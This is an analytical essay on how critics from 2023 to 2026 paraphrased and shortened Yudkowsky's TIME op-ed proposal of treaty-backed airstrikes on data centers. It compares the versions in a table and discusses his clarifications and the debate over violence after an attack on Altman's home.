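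Stokes's critics objected to the violence in his proposal, but they described it as a war that the United States might start, and they blamed him, his think tank or Washington's hawks. None of them concluded that everyone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China belongs to a violent movement, or asked whether Stokes's readers might firebomb a Chinese executive. Yudkowsky's opponents raised both kinds of concern about the AI safety movement, although his proposal had more conditions attached.

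There are some fair reasons for the difference. Stokes was writing for officials, who are unlikely to act alone on a report, while Yudkowsky was telling the general public that everyone was about to die. Somebody had also attacked Altman's home a few months before Stokes's report appeared, and the suspect had shared Yudkowsky's forecast. Those facts justify more concern about how frightened readers might react to the forecast, but they don't make an airstrike by an alliance more violent than one by the United States alone.

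## Whether the clarifications changed how the line was quoted

Yudkowsky's explanations had little visible effect on how opponents quoted him. His best-known critics wrote of airstrikes on data centers in June 2023 and again in April 2026, and both times, much like the first headlines, they did not mention the treaty or that the target would be in a country outside it. The one improvement was that later writers more often said he would risk a nuclear war, and less often said he wanted nuclear strikes or the war itself. Some opponents paraphrased him fairly in every period, and most of them seem to have worked directly from his text.

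### A baseline of one day

TIME published the op-ed on 29 March 2023 and Yudkowsky posted his first clarification the next day, so almost the only hostile paraphrases from before it are forum comments. The whole first week is a better baseline, because most people writing that week had little chance to see his clarifications. Solana is an exception, since he knew about them and dismissed them.

In the thread that jacquesthibs started on the night of publication, a critic wrote one of the earliest and fullest hostile paraphrases, saying that a prominent member of the community was "calling for governments to pre-commit to pre-emptive military strikes" on countries that allow the construction of powerful AI, including nuclear powers. The critic left out the agreement but kept the governments, the countries and the idea of committing in advance. Futurism's headline about bombing data centers,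 from about the same time, left out all of these and kept only the author. So both careful and careless versions were circulating before the clarifications could have influenced many people.

### From the first essay to the book reviews

Andreessen had more than nine weeks to take the clarifications into account. His essay of 6 June 2023 lists "military airstrikes on datacenters" among the restrictions that believers in killer AI want, and mentions neither the condition nor Yudkowsky's account of it. He linked to the op-ed on TIME's own site, but Yudkowsky's notes are in the copies that forums republished, one of which ends with a remark that "this version" adds them. A reader who followed the link would have found the full conditional but probably not the explanation.

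In his undated video script, Haldar accused Yudkowsky of "blithely" proposing airstrikes on any data center that might be training an AGI, and of accepting that a nuclear exchange could follow. He correctly described nuclear exchange as a risk rather than a plan, but left out the role of governments. He also complained that "the podcast hosts" should have stopped Yudkowsky at that point, so he was probably reacting to an interview. If so, he made this omission after hearing Yudkowsky explain the policy himself.

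The 2025 book gave critics a new text to quote. Transformer's fairly sympathetic review still mentioned the treaties and the idea of a threat, though it used the phrase "bombing data centers". A much more hostile review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "astoundingly casual authoritarianism", but it describes their policy more accurately than Andreessen had. It says a coalition of countries would use sabotage, cyberattacks or "conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centers and accept the risk of nuclear war. The review doesn't define "rogue", but the previous sentence is about banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips without oversight, which suggests what it means. The review also acknowledges that few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals.

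Reason is a libertarian magazine, and its reviewer objected to "militarized international bodies", so leaving out the governments would have undermined the argument. The word "conventional" is more interesting because it isn't in the op-ed, and Yudkowsky had to explain on Twitter in 2023 that he meant conventional weapons. The 2025 book included the word, and a hostile reviewer quoted it. Including the word in the text seems to have helped more than explaining it afterward.

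### After the firebombing

In April 2026 Tan wrote that Yudkowsky had "called for airstrikes on data centers", which is close to Andreessen's wording from three years earlier. He added that Yudkowsky had said the risk of a nuclear exchange was "preferable to a training run completing". Campbell's essay on the same attack describes the nuclear risk in almost the same words. The op-ed, by contrast, refers to large training runs in general, not to a single run about to finish.

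When two writers describe something in nearly the same words, and those words differ from the original's, one has probably read the other, or both have read a third writer. Tan had seen at least part of the op-ed, since he quoted its forecast of extinction in full, but he seems to have relied on a circulating paraphrase for its most contentious policy.

Six months later, Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, instead reproduced the nuclear-risk passage exactly, as an image. (The accusation in the title is unrelated to airstrikes.) The excerpt begins right after the airstrike sentence, so it omits the most famous line in the op-ed. The caption describes Yudkowsky as "advocating in favor of risking nuclear war" to stop AI research anywhere on Earth. "AI research" is broader than the large training runs he wrote about, but "risking" is correct.

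In the post, Gyges quotes the line exactly but still blames other people for it, describing everyone else in AI safety as "in effect, a smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's group and its ideas. As evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, Gyges mentions that he introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI. Altman and the DeepMind founders are poor examples of people who share Yudkowsky's policy, because they went on to found and run companies that his moratorium would stop from training new models.

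The table shows some of these versions beside the early ones. It includes two replies on X from April 2026 and a reader's comment in the newsletter of Human Progress, which publishes good news about living standards and technology.

| Wording | Date | States act | Non-signatory country building a cluster | That data center only | Airstrike | One author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in jacquesthibs's thread | From 29 March 2023 | Yes | Country, but no agreement | No | "Military strikes" | Yes |
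| Futurism, headline | First week | No | No | No | "Bombing" | Yes |
| Vice, opening summary | 31 March 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes, plus nuclear threats | Yes |
| Solana, title and subtitle | 4 April 2023 | "We" | No | No | "Bomb" | No |
| Andreessen | 6 June 2023 | "Military" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Transformer | Review of the 2025 book | Yes | Treaty only | No | "Bombing" | Book's two authors |
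| Reason | Review of the 2025 book | Yes | Only "rogue" | Plural | Yes, among other means | Book's two authors |
| Tan | April 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to Yudkowsky, "nuke other countries" | April 2026 | Implied | No | No | Nuclear | Yes |
| Reply to Elmore, "bomb a data center" | April 2026 | No | No | Any one | "Bomb" | No |
| Alioto, debating Shapira | April 2026 | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
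| Gyges, excerpt and caption | 23 October 2026 | Yes | No | No target | No | Yes |
| Haldar | Undated | No | No | Plural | Yes | Yes |
| Human Progress reader | Undated | Yes | No | Plural | "Bomb" | Yes |

These fourteen examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each version was. Tweets are also harder to find than articles and forum threads, and people delete them, as Yudkowsky did with his tweet about survivors. Shapira remembers Andreessen and others tweeting in 2023 that the op-ed was a call for violence, but his recollection doesn't include their exact words.

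Even so, the pattern in the column for the condition is hard to dismiss. Only Alioto kept the whole condition, and he had just heard somebody read the passage aloud. The choice between "airstrike" and "bomb" follows no such pattern. Yudkowsky complained about "bombing", but Andreessen and Tan, his two most prominent accusers, both used his own word, "airstrikes".

The clarifications were most likely to have worked on the nuclear claim. In June 2023 Andreessen still wrote that people were arguing for "nuclear war" itself. Reason, Tan and Gyges, all writing after the book came out, described a risk of nuclear war, which is what Yudkowsky had said he meant. His denial may have helped, but the op-ed also uses the word "risk" and none of the three passages mentions the denial, so the writers may have read the op-ed or a decent paraphrase of it. The person who told Yudkowsky in 2026 that he had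 approved of nuking other countries had evidently read neither.

### An opponent with the whole passage in front of him

Shapira opened his debate with Alioto by reading out the op-ed's paragraph of proposals. He said that people remember the article only for the line about airstrikes. The transcript, like Futurism's article, has a full stop before that line where TIME had a semicolon. This time the change did not mislead, because Alioto had heard the condition and objected to the condition itself.

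He criticized the idea of airstrikes on "someone building GPU data centers who are not part of a treaty". He said that if a data center under the Kremlin was using too many GPUs, the policy would be to bomb it "regardless of the consequences".

The clarifications support Alioto, because Yudkowsky's example in them was a GPU farm in Russia. The links Shapira published with the episode include the op-ed but not the notes or the 2026 essay, which could have helped his opponent more than him.

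Clarifications help when a critic has misread something. Alioto had read the sentence correctly and disliked it, so further explanation would have given him more to object to.

### The headline reply

Yudkowsky's explanations also gave his opponents new material. According to Tan, who gives no date, an unnamed journalist once asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centers himself if AI was so dangerous. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether people who saw a headline saying he had done it would conclude that AI had been stopped and they were safe. If not, he said, they already knew that such an attack wouldn't be effective.

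The journalist's question makes sense only if one has the short form of the line in mind. A person who supports armed border guards isn't expected to guard the border himself. But Yudkowsky took the question as one about results, and Tan printed his reply under the heading "The Most Revealing Answer". Tan told readers to notice that the reply wasn't "because violence is wrong", and concluded that Yudkowsky's restraint was "strategic, not moral".

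*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes the same argument at greater length. Yudkowsky asks people to imagine reading that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and says he gets "blank stares" when he asks whether the attack would have stopped AI for good. He argues that it wouldn't. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the company's rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent of the people, because everyone would still die slightly later. He also says that a parent whose child has cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis is.

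Yudkowsky wrote, "Even if you offer your soul to the Devil, the Devil is not buying." Critics could also quote that line to argue that he refrains from violence only because it doesn't work.

The essay also explains why Yudkowsky argues that violence would not work. He wrote that if he answered taunts by saying that people on his side have morals, some good people would nod, but others would be unconvinced. He chose an argument that would also reach people who don't trust him, but Tan took much the same argument as a reason for distrust. Yudkowsky's other statements also count against Tan's conclusion. In the essay he wished Altman no "fire in the night", and in 2023 he had written that shooting a city councilor is harmful to society even when the councilor is enforcing a bad law.

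Reason's reviewer had read the book's argument that violence would be ineffective, which appears in a two-sentence footnote addressed to desperate readers. The reviewer thought the book risked inviting terrorism and clearly found the footnote rather short, but reported it as a caution, which is the natural way to read it.

Tan went further and claimed an "unspoken agreement" in Yudkowsky's community that the attacker's greatest sin was bad timing, not method. The comments under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* allow a partial test of that claim. Many discuss whether violence works, with examples from the American Revolution to the Weather Underground. One reader had reviewed the research and was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. These comments do sound strategic, but that is to be expected in replies to an essay about effectiveness.

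One comment would have suited Tan much better than the headline reply. The commenter argued that legitimate force needn't come from an established state, since Parliament had been justified in fighting Charles I. The commenter added that people with no other recourse will act in self-defense, and that "we should neither expect nor hope" that the sane ones will hold back from acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This is alarming to read days or weeks after a firebombing, but the commenter was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who wrote in his essay that force should come only from a short list of known sources. Other readers argued against the comment.

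Yudkowsky gives another example of an explanation that backfired. He says he spelled out the airstrike so that nobody could mistake who would carry it out, but some people, whom he describes as "reaching pretty hard", read his plain wording as a disguised incitement to unlawful violence.

### Why the short form lasted

Length is part of the reason writers use the phrase "airstrikes on data centers" without Yudkowsky's explanation. The phrase has four words, while his original sentence has 38 and his notes of 30 and 31 March 2023 explaining it have well over a thousand. A writer with only half a sentence to spare will use the short phrase, whatever he thinks of Yudkowsky.

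The same thing happened to Stokes's report on China, though no feud was involved. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, with a summary written by software. The summary calls the option that Stokes wanted officials to consider a "proposal" and then a "recommendation", and it presents his own warning about escalation only as other people's concern.

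But length doesn't explain everything that writers dropped. The Human Progress reader kept both the states and the willingness in seven words, "nations should be willing to bomb datacenters". Andreessen's "military" adds only one word. Although the treaty and the country outside it are hard to fit into a headline, governments are easy to mention, so people who left governments out either didn't think they mattered or preferred the sentence without them.

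Some of them did have a motive for leaving out the state. An opponent can connect Yudkowsky with a young man's firebomb much more easily if no one has mentioned an air force. The person who asked Elmore why she didn't go and bomb a data center also needed the shortened version, because asking why she didn't order an airstrike would have been absurd. Critics tended to keep whatever they were objecting to, and Reason kept the state in because a critic of state power gains nothing by leaving it out.

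Yudkowsky thinks his misquoters were lying. He says that when he corrected them, they protested that he had "pretty much said that" and that the difference wasn't important. He answers that nobody would bother to lie about a difference that didn't matter. But their reply doesn't show that they were lying, because people often shorten things they consider unimportant, and someone who honestly sees no difference between an airstrike and a bombing would say the same thing. His account does show that some opponents heard the correction and dismissed it. Not every accuser relied on the line. Dossier blamed his movement for the attack on Altman's home and named the op-ed without mentioning airstrikes.

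Other opponents probably never saw the clarifications, which appeared on Twitter and then on sites where Yudkowsky already had sympathizers. In them, he said that threatening force is morally close to using it, and that the allies should strike Russia even if retaliation was certain. Both remarks are worse for him than anything in the airstrike sentence, and an opponent who had read them would have wanted to use them. Andreessen, Tan and the book's reviewers seem not to have used either one, which is some indirect evidence that they hadn't read the clarifications.

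Wider circulation of the clarifications might therefore have hurt Yudkowsky. It would have corrected the story about nuclear first strikes, but it would also have drawn attention to his willingness to accept a nuclear war that somebody else started. If he had kept quiet, the nuclear story might have spread further, or the argument might have died down sooner.

Yudkowsky's policy stayed much the same, so TIME had nothing to correct. In a new book in 2025, he and a co-author again said that governments should be ready to bomb data centers, and they gave a longer list of methods. He could object that "called for airstrikes on data centers" left out the treaty, the conditions for a strike and the role of governments, but he couldn't say he had stopped supporting the airstrikes.
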